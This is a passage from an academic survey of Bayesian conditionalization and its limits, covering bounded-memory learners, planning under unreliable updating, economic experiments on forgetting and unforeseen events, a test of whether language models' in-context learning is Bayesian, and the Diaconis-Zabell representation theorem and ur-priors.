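The economist Andrea Wilson (not the Wilson who reviewed Titelbaum's book) studied a related problem in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (2014). Her decision maker is a Bayesian with a limited number of memory states. After each signal, there is a fixed chance that the signals will stop, and the decision maker must then act. Wilson argued that the best way to use such a memory can account for several familiar biases, including beliefs that are slow to change, confirmation bias and polarization.

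The coin device shows how this can happen. If it starts in state 3, it will almost certainly end in state 5 after two heads and then two tails, but in state 1 after two tails and then two heads. A Bayesian would be back at 1/2 in both cases. The same tosses can also move two devices further apart. If one is in state 4 and another in state 2, and both register a head followed by two tails, the first moves up to state 5 and very probably stays there, while the second goes to state 3, then back to 2 and down to 1.

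We would call this prejudice in a person. Yet someone who had only five memory states and wanted to make as few errors as possible would choose a device that behaves this way. Such habits are therefore compatible with making good use of a limited memory. But people have far more than five states, so the model doesn't show that limited memory causes their biases.

### What to keep

A learner with a small memory loses less if it can look over everything before deciding what to keep. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026), a paper about memory for language-model agents, gives an exact condition for when different histories can share a memory state. Whether or not the histories are similar, they can share a state for a given question with a loss of at most ε if and only if some single action comes within ε of the best action for each of them.

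For the coin, a history with three more heads than tails can share a state with one that has 300 more, because "60%" is the best guess after both. By this test, two states are enough: "more heads" and "more tails". Two aren't enough for Hellman and Cover's device, because it has to choose each new state using only its present state and the latest toss, not the whole history. The 2026 paper limits the number of states available when the agent acts, but not what the agent can store or process beforehand.

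Finding the best way to group histories is still hard. Suppose there are three patients and three drugs, and each drug cures a different two of the patients. Any two patients could share a state, because one drug cures both, but all three could not, because no drug cures all three. So it isn't enough to compare histories in pairs. The paper proves that deciding whether a given number of states can keep the loss within a given limit is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. In tests on long conversations, retrieving passages by how well they matched a description recovered 66% of those needed for an answer. The paper's own method, which separates histories only when the data show that they call for different answers, recovered 83%.

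Even a learner with unlimited memory may be unable to do the calculation. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) considers people who know how a signal came about but have no table of how probable it is under each hypothesis. A drug regulator, for example, may know how a trial works without knowing how probable its result would be if the drug were unsafe. Liu proves that, on a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast method always finds the best action, unless one action is best whatever the truth is. This holds even if only two signals are possible, because the probability of a signal can depend on whether a complicated logical formula is true for more than half of the possible inputs. If there are few enough possible signals, a learner who simulates the process many times will probably choose well on average, though perhaps not after every signal.

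### Planning to be early

People also make mistakes in updating, and they often know they will. Miriam Schoenfield argued in 2015 that this changes which plan they should adopt. For example, if someone who is always late needs to leave the house at 10:15, she should plan to leave at 10:00, because she will leave too late if she plans to leave at 10:15.

In Schoenfield's terms, leaving at 10:15 is the best plan to follow and leaving at 10:00 is the best plan to make. For beliefs, the best plan to follow is the one with the highest expected accuracy if the believer carries it out correctly. Greaves and Wallace compared plans this way. The best plan to make is the one that leads to the most accurate credences on average, allowing for the times she fails to carry it out.

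Sophie Horowitz's *Plans, Learning, and Deferring* (2025) discusses a standard example. A pilot works out from her instruments that she has enough fuel to reach Paris, then notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs judgement. Her altitude has no bearing on the fuel, so if she conditionalized correctly on everything she knows, she would still be confident of reaching Paris. But suppose, for illustration, that pilots at this altitude get such calculations wrong 40% of the time without noticing. Her expected squared error is then 0.40 if she plans to trust her calculation completely, and 0.25 if she plans to suspend judgement with a credence of 0.5.

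### An old friend at the café

In *Updating Without Evidence*, Isaacs and Russell (2022) work out in general what an unreliable learner should plan. They place no limits on her plans, so she may even plan to follow the "truth rule", which gives credence 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood. They then calculate what credences she is likely to end up with if she tries.

In one of their cases, from Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, a woman in a café is waiting for a friend she hasn't seen for years. The next person through the door is equally likely to be her friend or a similar-looking stranger. She always recognizes her friend, but when it is a stranger, half the time she responds just as she would to her friend. She can't correct this by examining how sure she feels, because she misreads her feelings as easily as she misreads faces.

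She might plan to be certain if it is her friend, and to keep a credence of 1/2 if it is a stranger, since a strange face leaves her unsure. But a quarter of the time she will end up certain that a stranger is her friend. The table gives her credence that it is her friend under four plans, and the expected squared error of each plan.

| Plan | Friend (1/2) | Stranger, mistaken for friend (1/4) | Stranger, not mistaken (1/4) | Expected error |
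|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain if friend, 1/2 if stranger | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.313 |
| Truth rule | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Stay at 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 2/3 if friend, 0 if stranger | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.167 |

The natural plan is worse than ignoring who comes in. The best plan is to have credence 2/3 that it is her friend when it is, and credence 0 when it is a stranger. Two thirds of the people she responds to as her friend are her friend, and everyone she responds to as a stranger is a stranger. Oddly, she should plan to be less confident when her friend comes in, even though she never makes a mistake in that situation. The plan isn't conditionalization, because her credence moves from 1/2 to 2/3 without ruling anything out.

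Isaacs and Russell model her as guessing which state she is in and then adopting the credences she planned for that state. They prove that the best credences to plan for a state are her old credences conditional on her guessing that state. They also prove that this amounts to conditionalizing on one of a list of exclusive alternatives exactly when she never mistakes one alternative for another and her guess doesn't depend on the details within an alternative. For example, a parent predicting whether a child will be cranky this evening meets both conditions if the parent can tell whether the child has napped.

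The plan that seems natural can still be best when these conditions fail. In an example from Timothy Williamson, a clock has a single hand and no markings. Suppose the hand can be in any of 12 positions, and an observer's guess is equally likely to be the true position, the one before it or the one after it. Her best plan is to divide her credence equally between the true position and its two neighbours, as she would if her evidence were that the hand is in one of those three. If the hand is at 3 but she takes it to be at 4, she will divide her credence between 3, 4 and 5. The plan works here because she is as likely to mistake 3 for 4 as 4 for 3, whereas in the café all the mistakes are in the same direction.

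Sometimes the best plan depends on how we measure accuracy. Isaacs and Russell describe someone whose brother has a 90% chance of getting into music school if he wins a competition and a 10% chance if he loses. She is so anxious that she can only sustain credences of 0, 1/2 and 1. If he wins, being certain that he will get in has an expected squared error of 0.1, compared with 0.25 for a credence of 1/2. But a logarithmic measure gives an infinite penalty for being certain of something false, so by that measure she should stay at 1/2.

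Schwarz, in *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, accepts much of this but distinguishes ideal norms from second-best ones. The anxious sister ought to have a credence of 0.9, so all three credences are wrong, though we can still ask which of them she should settle for. Being imperfect at recognizing faces is not irrational in the same way. This seems right, and it makes the café a more serious problem for conditionalization than the music competition.

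Schwarz also doubts that updating usually involves a guess about which world is actual, or that every plan would involve the same guess. Isaacs and Russell had already answered that the guess is a device for calculating how a believer's credences will vary with the facts, and need not be psychologically real. They accept that it doesn't fit some cases, including the anxious sister's.

### Are there really two standards?

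Topey argues that we should recommend the same rule whether we look for the best plan to follow or the best plan to make. Greaves and Wallace compared only some of the possible plans. They left out the truth rule, for instance, because following it requires information the believer doesn't have. Topey takes the remaining plans to be those a believer can be sure of carrying out if she adopts them. Making such a plan has the same expected accuracy as following it.

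That leaves plans she can't be sure of carrying out. Suppose the woman in the café plans "2/3 if friend, 0 if stranger". She will actually have credence 2/3 if it is her friend, and either 2/3 or 0, with equal chances, if it is a stranger. Topey counts this pattern as a rule too, and she can be sure of following it, because she only has to try to follow the original plan. Trying to follow an impossible rule therefore can't lead to better credences than the best available rule. If it did, the resulting pattern would itself be an available rule, and better than the best one.

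The argument depends on allowing rules that involve chance. Isaacs and Russell point out that, without chance, the only plans someone looking at the unmarked clock can be sure of following give the same credences whatever the time, so she would learn nothing from the clock. She might mistake 3 for 4, 4 for 5, and so on round the dial, so such a plan can't give different credences at any two neighbouring positions.

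Topey concludes that Schoenfield's dispute with Greaves and Wallace is really about how idealized the believer should be. Their believer has no cognitive limitations and knows it, so she could never have reason to expect that she will fail to conditionalize, and she has no use for I'd-be-late planning. The pilot and the woman in the café do have reason to expect that they will fail. Topey's proof therefore clarifies the dispute but does not justify conditionalization for either of them.

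In the paper for the Aristotelian Society, Horowitz rejects conditionalization as a plan on both standards. A believer judging a plan to follow considers situations in which she carries it out. In those situations E is true, but she has also learned E and adopted the credence she planned, which can matter. Suppose a man's friend is choosing him a red or a spotted salamander, and she uncannily matches her choice to what he believes. If he is undecided, she tosses a coin. Once he learns that his pet is a salamander, a credence of 1/2 in "red" seems reasonable, and its squared error is 0.25. If he plans to be certain that it is red, it will be red, and his error will be 0. So the best plan to follow is to adopt a belief for which he has no evidence. Judging the plan by what happens when he tries to carry it out doesn't support conditionalization either, as the pilot's case shows.

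Horowitz defends conditionalization as a disposition instead. We judge plans from the point of view of the person making them, but we can judge dispositions from outside. If someone thinks that a lizard would be green and then learns that her pet is a lizard, a disposition to conclude that it is green rather than blue makes sense given her own beliefs. A disposition to respond to facts she hasn't learned would make her even more accurate, but Horowitz holds that we expect people to respond only to what they have learned. This is a sensible way to distinguish rationality from omniscience, but it comes close to assuming that conditionalization is right, and Horowitz leaves the details of the defence open.

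### Not knowing what one has learned

In *Just as Planned*, Zendejas Medina (2023) still talks about plans but changes when a person must follow one. He considers people who have learned something without being certain what it was. Hild and Schoenfield recommend that these people conditionalize on the fact that they have learned E. Zendejas Medina gives an example of how strange this advice can be.

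Suppose a woman is about to open her eyes, and her credence is 0.89 that she will see her hand, 0.01 that a demon will make it look as if she has a hand when she has none, and 0.10 that she will see no hand at all. Williamson and other externalists think that if she does see her hand, her evidence is that she has one. If the demon deceives her, her evidence is only that she seems to see one, and she can't tell that this is all the evidence she has.

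Suppose the demon deceives her. If she conditionalizes on seeming to see a hand, her credence that she has one becomes 0.89/0.90, or about 0.99. But "I have learned only that I seem to see a hand" is true only if the demon is deceiving her. If she conditionalizes on that, she becomes certain, correctly, that a demon is deceiving her, even though she could not have worked this out from what she has learned.

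Zendejas Medina compares the deceived woman to a poker player who plans to raise if she has the best cards at the table. The player does have the best cards, but she isn't required to raise because she can't see the other players' cards. Someone is required to follow a plan only once she has learned that its condition holds. The deceived woman has learned that she seems to see a hand, but she hasn't learned that this is all she has learned. She is therefore required to follow her plan for the first condition but not a plan for the second.

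Zendejas Medina derives this from two principles. If what someone learns doesn't rule out any of the possibilities a plan was meant for, she has no reason to revise the plan. And if her evidence entails the plan's condition, she should carry out the plan. A person who thought yesterday that a raincoat was best if it rained can't defend taking an umbrella today by saying she has since learned that it is raining. From these principles and some standard assumptions about preferences, he argues that the believer should conditionalize on E, whether or not she can tell that she has learned it. One version of his argument is based on accuracy and another on bets. Someone who doubts that earlier plans ever bind later selves can reject the first principle, and he admits he has no argument against such general scepticism.

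Zendejas Medina's answer seems to conflict with Isaacs and Russell's over the woman in the café. If her evidence settles the matter when her friend comes in but leaves it open when a stranger does, his rule requires credences of 1 and 1/2, which was the worst plan in the table. He says that a proposal by Gallow, similar to Isaacs and Russell's, belongs to a less idealized standard that allows for people's fallibility, while his own rule is for believers who lack information but make no mistakes in using what they have. If the woman could follow his rule without fail, her expected squared error would be 0.125, lower than any she can achieve with her usual mistakes.

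But a woman whose credences always differed between friends and strangers could eliminate her error entirely by being certain that every stranger was a stranger. Zendejas Medina has to say that she is not at fault for staying at 1/2. He argues that she hasn't learned that the person is a stranger, so she doesn't have to follow a plan for that situation, however accurate it would make her.

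## Experiments on people and language models

The diner, Jan's friend and the woman in the café are invented, so philosophers can give them whatever credences suit the argument. Testing a real learner is harder, because the experimenter has to know what the learner believed at the start and exactly what it learned. Economists have tried this with people who forget and with people who encounter an outcome nobody had mentioned to them, and statisticians have tried it with language models.

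### Reviews remembered for a day

Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, asked people online about three imaginary products, each with a number of reviews. For each product, participants estimated how likely it was that a randomly chosen review was positive. They knew that the number of positive reviews had been drawn at random, with every number equally likely, so the right answer was 50% before they learned anything else.

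Each participant then received a statistic about one product, a story about another and nothing about the third. The statistic might be that 4 out of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive, in which case the Bayesian answer would be between 31% and 33%, depending on how many reviews there were in total. The story gave the rating from one randomly selected review and a few sentences about the reviewer's experience, such as a bad evening at a sushi restaurant.

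Participants answered immediately and again a day later. They knew from the start that the information would matter for both answers, and a good answer raised their chance of winning $30. Of the 1,500 people who took the first part, 985 ended up in the final sample. The researchers excluded anyone who admitted to writing the information down. The table covers statistics and those stories whose details matched the rating.

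| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift from 50%, immediately | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Average shift from 50%, a day later | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Share of the shift that faded | 73% | about a third |
| Recalled the kind of information and its direction | 27% | 61% |

Immediately after seeing a statistic, participants shifted their answers by an average close to the 22.0 points that conditionalization requires. This overstates the match a little, because the researchers also excluded people who had moved the wrong way after a statistic. Stories have no exact Bayesian answer, since nobody can say precisely how much a description of stale fish should count. That doesn't affect the comparison between the two days, because participants learned nothing new about the products overnight, so on either of Meacham's readings of the rule their answers should have stayed the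 same.

After a statistic, the average answer moved nearly three quarters of the way back to the prior. This average seems to combine people who remembered the statistic with people who didn't. If the 27% who recalled its direction had kept the full shift of 20.6 points and everyone else had returned to 50%, the average shift would have been 5.5 points, close to the observed 5.6. The same calculation for stories gives 11.2 points, a little below the observed 12.3. This is only a rough check, and it doesn't describe individuals accurately, because fewer than 15% of those who remembered gave exactly the same answer on both days. But Graeber and colleagues found that the effects of stories and statistics lasted about equally well among people who could recall them, so most of the difference between the two comes from people forgetting them altogether.

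On average, the people who forgot behaved much like the man who forgot his spaghetti, returning to roughly the credence that their remaining evidence supported. Hardly any of them could have deferred to their earlier selves, because only about 1.5% of participants mentioned the answer they had given the day before. But the experiment can't show that they reasoned their way back to the prior, because the prior was 50%, which is also what people tend to say when they have no idea. Using a prior of 10%, like the man's credence in spaghetti, would separate the two explanations.

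The researchers also investigated why statistics fade faster than stories. When they asked people to imagine a typical review to go with a statistic, the statistic's immediate effect stayed the same, but its effect a day later was larger. When they increased the number of products from one to three to six, the gap between stories and statistics grew. They concluded that similar memories interfere with one another, and that a story's details make it easier to tell apart from the rest.

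How long a piece of evidence keeps affecting someone's beliefs therefore depends partly on how distinctive it is, not just on how strongly it supports a hypothesis. A day later, a single review with a story attached had more than twice the effect of a statistic about several reviews. Each product in the experiment came with at most one piece of information, but outside the experiment people often hear both kinds of evidence about the same thing. Someone who conditionalized perfectly on whatever she still remembered would then give anecdotes too much influence, unless she allowed for her tendency to forget statistics. Memory isn't the only reason stories are influential. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) found that people's beliefs were further from the rational benchmark after false stories than after false quantitative information, and that people were more confident in them.

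### A third prize in the urn

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2022) report what they believe are the first experiments on how people's beliefs respond to unforeseen events. They tested whether people keep the ratios between their old credences, as reverse Bayesianism requires.

In the first experiment, 344 students in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws from an urn with 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190. The students didn't know these numbers. They estimated the probability of each prize, under a payment scheme designed to reward honest answers. The experimenters then revealed a second urn, showed the students a ball from it and emptied it into the first. The second urn held 15 balls with a new prize, worth 15 tokens for some groups and 375 for others. The students then estimated again.

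It is difficult to surprise people without deceiving them. The experimenters told half of the groups at the start that the urn held "two and only two prizes", which was true at the time, and settled the bets on the original urn before adding anything. They told the other groups that new balls might be added, and the new prize could immediately affect those groups' earnings.

In all four groups, the students lowered their estimates for both old prizes, by about 0.2 in total. When Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2023) presented the results, they reported what happened to the ratio between the two estimates:

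| | Told "only two", new prize 15 | Told "only two", new prize 375 | Warned, new prize 15 | Warned, new prize 375 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 75 | 75 | 93 | 100 |
| Kept the ratio exactly | 23 | 12 | 23 | 10 |
| Ratio moved, by direction | 29 and 23 | 31 and 32 | 33 and 37 | 29 and 61 |
| p-value, corrected for four tests | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.043 |

In three groups, the ratio was about as likely to rise as to fall. In the fourth, it moved in the same direction for 61 of the 100 students, although the average change was tiny. Apart from this small shift, the ratios held on average, but only about a fifth of the students kept theirs exactly. The result therefore supports reverse Bayesianism more as a description of the group than of each student.

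The experiment was also an easy test for the rule, because adding new balls to an urn can't change its ratio of 80s to 190s, and anyone who saw the experimenters add them could work that out. The new prize was irrelevant to comparing the old ones, and Steele and Stefánsson think the ratio of the old prizes' probabilities should stay the same in such cases. The experiment didn't test what people do when a new possibility bears on an old comparison, as in the cinema case.

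The students' two initial estimates didn't have to add up to 1, but they did for 327 of the 344 students, including nearly all of those who had heard that new balls might arrive. Those estimates left no probability for any other prize, and if the students' credence in one was 0, they couldn't have reached their later estimates by conditionalizing. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell a draw from the original urn, students in the warned groups wanted about 135 to 138 tokens on average, compared with 110 in the other groups. They may have been allowing for a new prize, much as Mahtani's guest could be half prepared for another tenant without having thought of one. However, Becker and colleagues point out that people tend to ask more for anything uncertain, and the students may have meant their probabilities to describe only the urn as it stood.

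In the second experiment, 174 students at Warwick Business School drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns, each containing two to four colours. After every draw they estimated the probability of each colour they had seen and of "any other possible color". Becker and colleagues ran 11 tests of whether the ratios between estimates for the old colours shifted when a third or fourth colour turned up, and found no significant shift after correcting for the number of tests. For some urns, nearly half of the students kept a ratio exactly the same. Many of these students hadn't changed their old estimates at all, perhaps because a button let them re-enter their previous answers.

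On de Canson's view, someone who thinks of a new possibility divides up a catch-all she already had. If the students had done only that, their credences in the old colours wouldn't have changed. But on average these credences fell by between 0.02 and 0.07, and the new colour and "any other" together got more than "any other" had before. The researchers attribute this to the familiar bias of giving a possibility more credence once it has been spelled out. Some of the increase may be reasonable, though, because drawing an unexpected colour is evidence that such colours are more common than one thought. A student who conditionalized would also have raised her estimate of how common they are.

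People don't always preserve the ratios. The published version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), reports that people follow reverse Bayesianism when the new situation contains parts of the old one. If the whole arrangement may have changed, they eventually drop their old model for a completely different one. This fits Pettigrew's suggestion that a new possibility can make someone stop treating her old credences as a guide. It also makes reverse Bayesianism harder to use to predict people's beliefs, because we first have to know whether they think the whole arrangement may have changed.

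### Language models that continue a list

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. If its prompt contains examples, its predictions adapt to them without further training, which researchers call in-context learning. Several groups had proposed that this is approximately Bayesian inference. Falck, Wang and Holmes tested the idea in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), using the property that a believer who conditionalizes expects her credences to stay the same on average.

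Suppose the prompt lists 50 tosses of a coin of unknown bias, 15 of them heads. A Bayesian who began by treating every bias as equally likely gives heads on the next toss a probability of 16/52, or 0.308. If she imagines that toss and adds it to the list, her prediction for the following toss becomes 17/53 after heads and 16/53 after tails. The average is

16/52 × 17/53 + 36/52 × 16/53 = 16/52

so the imagined toss makes no difference on average. She can learn from the coin but not from her own guesses about it. Falck and colleagues had language models continue such lists many times and checked whether the later entries drifted away from the first prediction. They also checked whether each entry was as closely related to entries much further down the list as to the next one, as it should be if the order doesn't matter. They compared the results with those of an actual Bayesian model put through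 the same procedure.

The experiments covered Llama 2, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some cases, GPT-4. With 50 coin tosses in the prompt and 25 more to generate, most models stayed within the Bayesian range, and GPT-4 was the main exception. Departures were more common with 100 more to generate. When the prompt listed numbers drawn from a bell curve instead of tosses, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian model in other versions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the prompt described a list of invented patients in words. Patients with a certain symptom had a 70% chance of having a disease, and those without it had a 30% chance.

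The researchers also measured how uncertainty falls as the list grows, because a program that always predicted heads with probability 1/2 would pass both checks. For a Bayesian, four times as many tosses should cut the spread of her estimates of the bias by about half. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came close to this pattern. Uncertainty fell too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when the list was short. The older GPT-3 did better on the coin lists than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, possibly because OpenAI trained the later models to follow instructions.

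Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The newest of the models dates from 2023, so the result is about older models, and it depends on the assumption that the order of the evidence doesn't matter. A language model writes a list one entry at a time. Its present probability that the 100th entry will be heads is therefore always the average of the probabilities it might give that entry after writing the ones in between, so no test could show a violation of the no-expected-change property in this sense. However, the model can give different probabilities of heads to the 51st and 100th entries. That is a mistake for anyone who is certain that the order of the tosses doesn't matter, but a Bayesian who suspected that someone might swap the coin could do the same. The failed tests therefore show that the models don't conditionalize from a starting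 point on which order is irrelevant, though some other starting point might fit.

The researchers partly allow for this. They suggest that at each step a model may have a small chance of departing from the task, for instance by starting to treat the list as another kind of text. If that chance were 1%, the model would depart in 22% of continuations with 25 entries and in 63% of those with 100. They therefore concentrated on short continuations. The failures on the bell curve and the patients occurred with only 50 and 40 new entries, respectively.

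Finding a prior that makes a model's order-dependent predictions coherent wouldn't help someone who knows that the order of the data is irrelevant. Falck and colleagues imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest, so it can decide whether to stop the trial early. If the model fails the test, its prediction for a patient can depend on whether it fills in patient 51 or patient 100 first. The company numbered its patients arbitrarily, so it has good reason not to use those predictions.

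## What the cases share, and which rules cover several of them

Conditionalization gives a wrong instruction, or none, in most of the cases so far, but for different reasons. The table lists the assumption that fails in each case and whether a bookmaker who knows no more than the believer could guarantee a profit.

| Case | Assumption that fails | Guaranteed profit for the bookmaker? | Proposed repair |
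|---|---|---|---|
| Football fan who announces 0.5 | none | yes | plan to conditionalize |
| Forgotten dinner | she keeps her evidence | no | Generalized Conditionalization, or an ur-prior |
| Road to Shangri-La | she keeps her evidence | no | return to 1/2, or stay certain |
| Duplicate brain | truth doesn't vary with time or place | from the original alone, but not from both men together | go to 1/2, or stay confident |
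| Prisoner without a clock | truth doesn't vary with time or place | no | the shifting rule, or replacing "now" |
| Sleeping Beauty | truth doesn't vary with time or place; she keeps her evidence | depends on her credence and how she makes decisions | 1/3, or one of several routes to 1/2 |
| Jan's politics | the list of possibilities stays the same | no | reverse Bayesianism, or a catch-all |
| Mercury's orbit | the list stays the same; she can do the calculation | no | learn the entailment, or start again from earlier credences |
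| Five-state device | she keeps her evidence | no | the best rule for its memory |
| Friend at the café | she can tell what she has learned | yes if she plans for 1 or 1/2, no if for 2/3 or 0 | plan for 2/3 or 0 |

The bookmaker can't exploit most of these believers without something they lack, such as a note of what was on the plate, a watch, or the idea of a leftist before Jan's friend has it. If he already had that idea, he could sell her a ticket on "conservative" for £0.50, mention leftists, and buy it back for £0.40. The five-state device is safe from him if it sets its credence by its present state, because 84% is also the right credence for a bookmaker who sees only that state.

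By contrast, the bookmaker can make a guaranteed profit from the woman in the café without recognizing anyone. Suppose she becomes certain it is her friend when her friend comes in, and stays at 1/2 when a stranger does. Beforehand, the bookmaker buys from her, for $0.50, a ticket that pays $1 if it is her friend. They also bet $0.25 at even odds, and she wins if it is her friend. Once someone has come in, he offers to sell the ticket back for $1 and, if she refuses, for $0.50. If it is her friend, she pays $1, so he makes $0.50 on the ticket and loses $0.25 on the bet. If it is a stranger, she pays $0.50, so he breaks even on the ticket and wins $0.25 on the bet, for the same total profit of $0.25.

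### How cheap a Bayesian description is

A defender of conditionalization could say that many of the other believers do conditionalize, but on something they can't put into words. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved in 1982 exactly when a change in beliefs can be described this way. Huttegger's *Superconditioning* (2024) explains and extends their theorem.

Let p be someone's old credences and q her new ones, over the same list of possibilities. We may divide the possibilities as finely as we like, using distinctions she has never thought of. The question is whether there is then some E such that conditionalizing on it turns p into q. Diaconis and Zabell showed that there is if and only if some number B satisfies

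q(w) ≤ B × p(w) for every possibility w

The condition is necessary because the part of w in which E is true can't be more probable than w itself. If E has probability e, that part has probability e × q(w), which is therefore at most p(w). So q(w) is at most p(w)/e, and we can take B to be 1/e.

The condition is also sufficient, because we can define a signal that arrives with probability q(w) / (B × p(w)) when w is true. The condition ensures that this probability never exceeds 1. The signal's overall probability is 1/B, and conditionalizing on it turns p into q.

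With a finite list of possibilities, some B will work unless a possibility has risen from 0. With an infinite list, there may be no such B even if no possibility has risen from 0. Suppose someone's credence that a machine will break down on day n is 2/3ⁿ and then becomes 1/2ⁿ. The ratio of new credence to old is 1.5ⁿ/2, which exceeds any B when n is large enough.

We can now work out what evidence each believer would have needed:

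| Change of credence | Imaginary evidence | Highest prior probability of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty, in heads: 1/2 to 1/3 | twice as likely after tails | 0.75 |
| Delia, in kebabs being healthy: 0.7 to 0.9 | 3.9 times as likely if they are healthy | 0.78 |
| Diner, in spaghetti: 0.99 to 0.1 | 891 times as likely if he ate something else | 0.011 |
| Diner, in spaghetti: 1 to 0.1 | none | |
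| Anyone, in a new hypothesis: 0 to 0.2 | none | |

If the believer had assigned no credence at all to the new hypothesis, rather than a credence of 0, the theorem doesn't apply until she adds it to her old list, for instance by splitting a catch-all hypothesis.

A representation of this kind may explain nothing. Beauty's imaginary evidence matches what the inspector learns by finding her awake. Some thirders say she has this evidence too, but Darren Bradley denies it. The theorem can't settle their dispute, because it would represent her change in credence the same way if she had picked 1/3 by throwing a dart. The theorem also lets us treat Delia's drinking as evidence about kebabs. Even Fickle Frank counts as conditionalizing every few hours, provided he never gives any interpretation of quantum mechanics a credence of 0.

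Huttegger obtains a stronger test by considering all the credences a believer might come to have, not just the ones she ends up with. Call them q₁, q₂ and so on. We can represent the whole arrangement as conditioning on one of a list of exclusive alternatives if and only if

p(w) = b₁ × q₁(w) + b₂ × q₂(w) + … for every possibility w

for some weights b₁, b₂ and so on that are never negative and add up to 1. This is the reflection principle without the requirement that the weights match her own expectations, much like the weak version that Halpern kept for the prisoner.

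A thirder's move now fails the test. Beauty knows on Sunday that her credence in heads will be 1/3 when she wakes, so her Sunday credence of 1/2 can't be a weighted average of her possible later credences. If the diner who begins at 0.99 might later have a credence of either 0.1 or 1, he passes only with a weight of 1/90 on forgetting. In Talbott's story he is almost sure that he will forget, so the representation badly misdescribes his situation. Delia, whose credence will be 0.7 or 0.9, passes only if her drunken credence gets a weight of 0.

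Huttegger treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for rational learning. He describes a believer who will end up in one of two states and, in either state, will be 90% confident that she is in the other. If her present credence in each is 1/2, she passes, although she will be badly wrong about which state she is in. Failing the test does not make someone irrational either. The man who goes from certainty to 0.1 fails it because he has forgotten something, not because he has learned irrationally.

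The representation would explain something if we had independent reason to believe that the hidden evidence exists. Huttegger mentions a model by Skyrms in which an engineer sees an automaton's credences shift but can find no proposition that accounts for the change. The automaton is in fact conditionalizing on propositions in its machine language, which the engineer can't read. Someone could check this by examining the machine. We have no similar reason to think that a forgotten dinner leaves behind a signal that would be 891 times as likely if the person had eaten a different dish.

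### Starting again from an ur-prior

Conditionalizing an ur-prior on present evidence is the most general of the proposed replacements. In symbols, where Ur is the ur-prior and E is everything the believer now has as evidence,

Cr_now(A) = Ur(A | E)

The formula doesn't use yesterday's credences, so it doesn't carry over yesterday's mistakes or facts the learner has since forgotten. Time-slice theorists can accept the rule if the ur-prior is part of the learner's present state.

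The formula has little content until we say what the ur-prior and the evidence are. Huttegger also shows that any two sets of credences over a finite list come from a common prior if we may invent the evidence. The average of the two sets can serve as that prior, because neither credence in a possibility can be more than twice the average. We can use the rule to criticize Fickle Frank only if we apply it to the evidence he really has. That evidence is the same at ten o'clock and at noon, so a single ur-prior can't give him different credences at the two times.

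Meacham compares three accounts of the ur-prior. On the first, it is the credences the believer began life with. On the second, it is any function that gives her credences at every moment when conditionalized on her evidence at that moment, whether or not the function itself ever matched her credences. On the third, it represents her evidential standards, roughly what she now finds plausible apart from her evidence. The table shows how a rule based on each account handles the problems for conditionalization.

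| Ur-prior | Forgetting | Beliefs about the time | New hypotheses | Past errors in updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First credences | handles most cases | fails | fails in general | corrects them |
| Any function that fits all her credences | handles it | handles them | fails | can't correct them |
| Present standards | handles it | handles them if her standards are reasonable | handles them | corrects them |

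Meacham uses robots to show the problems with first credences. If a fact is already in a robot's memory when someone switches the robot on, its first credences include that fact, and deleting the fact later doesn't change what the rule prescribes. If the robot starts out certain that it is nine o'clock, an hour later the rule still prescribes certainty that it is nine, or prescribes nothing if a clock has ruled that out.

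Requiring a single function to fit a believer's credences throughout her life avoids both problems, since the same function can give "it is nine" a credence of 1 given one clock reading and 0 given another. But if she updates wrongly even once, there may be no function that fits all her credences, and then she can't comply with the rule whatever she does later. The rule also forbids her to change her credence in a new theory without new evidence.

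Because evidential standards can change, this version can allow Jan's friend to take leftists seriously as soon as she thinks of them. But it leaves open the difficult question of how her standards should change, and Frank could comply by changing his every few hours. Meacham replies that there may be no rules for changing one's standards, or that there may be further rules which this one doesn't need to include. Either answer is consistent, but the rule still doesn't specify how far Jan's friend should lower her credence in "conservative", only that it should match her new standards.

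The rule also risks being trivial. If a person's standards are just her dispositions to form beliefs, it requires her to believe whatever she is disposed to believe. Meacham therefore prefers a version on which she should use the reasonable standards closest to her own. This requires a measure of closeness, which nobody has supplied, and a way to break ties. If two reasonable sets of standards are equally close, a rule that lets her choose afresh each time also lets her switch between them for no reason. A rule that makes her keep to one for life gives her no guidance after a single lapse, and a rule that names one in advance favours it arbitrarily. The difficulty disappears if each body of evidence supports just one set of credences. Meacham still considers his preferred version especially promising.

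An ur-prior does link a person's credences at different times in one way. Huttegger shows that if her evidence at each of two times will be one item from a list of exclusive alternatives, there can be no bet that she is certain to consider favourable at the first time and unfavourable at the second. A thirder seems to be a counterexample. On Sunday she would pay $0.40 for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads, but she will think that price too high whenever she wakes in the experiment. An ur-prior can produce both attitudes only because "it is Sunday" and "I am awake in the experiment" are alternatives on a single list of her possible locations in time.

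### When the evidence is not transparent

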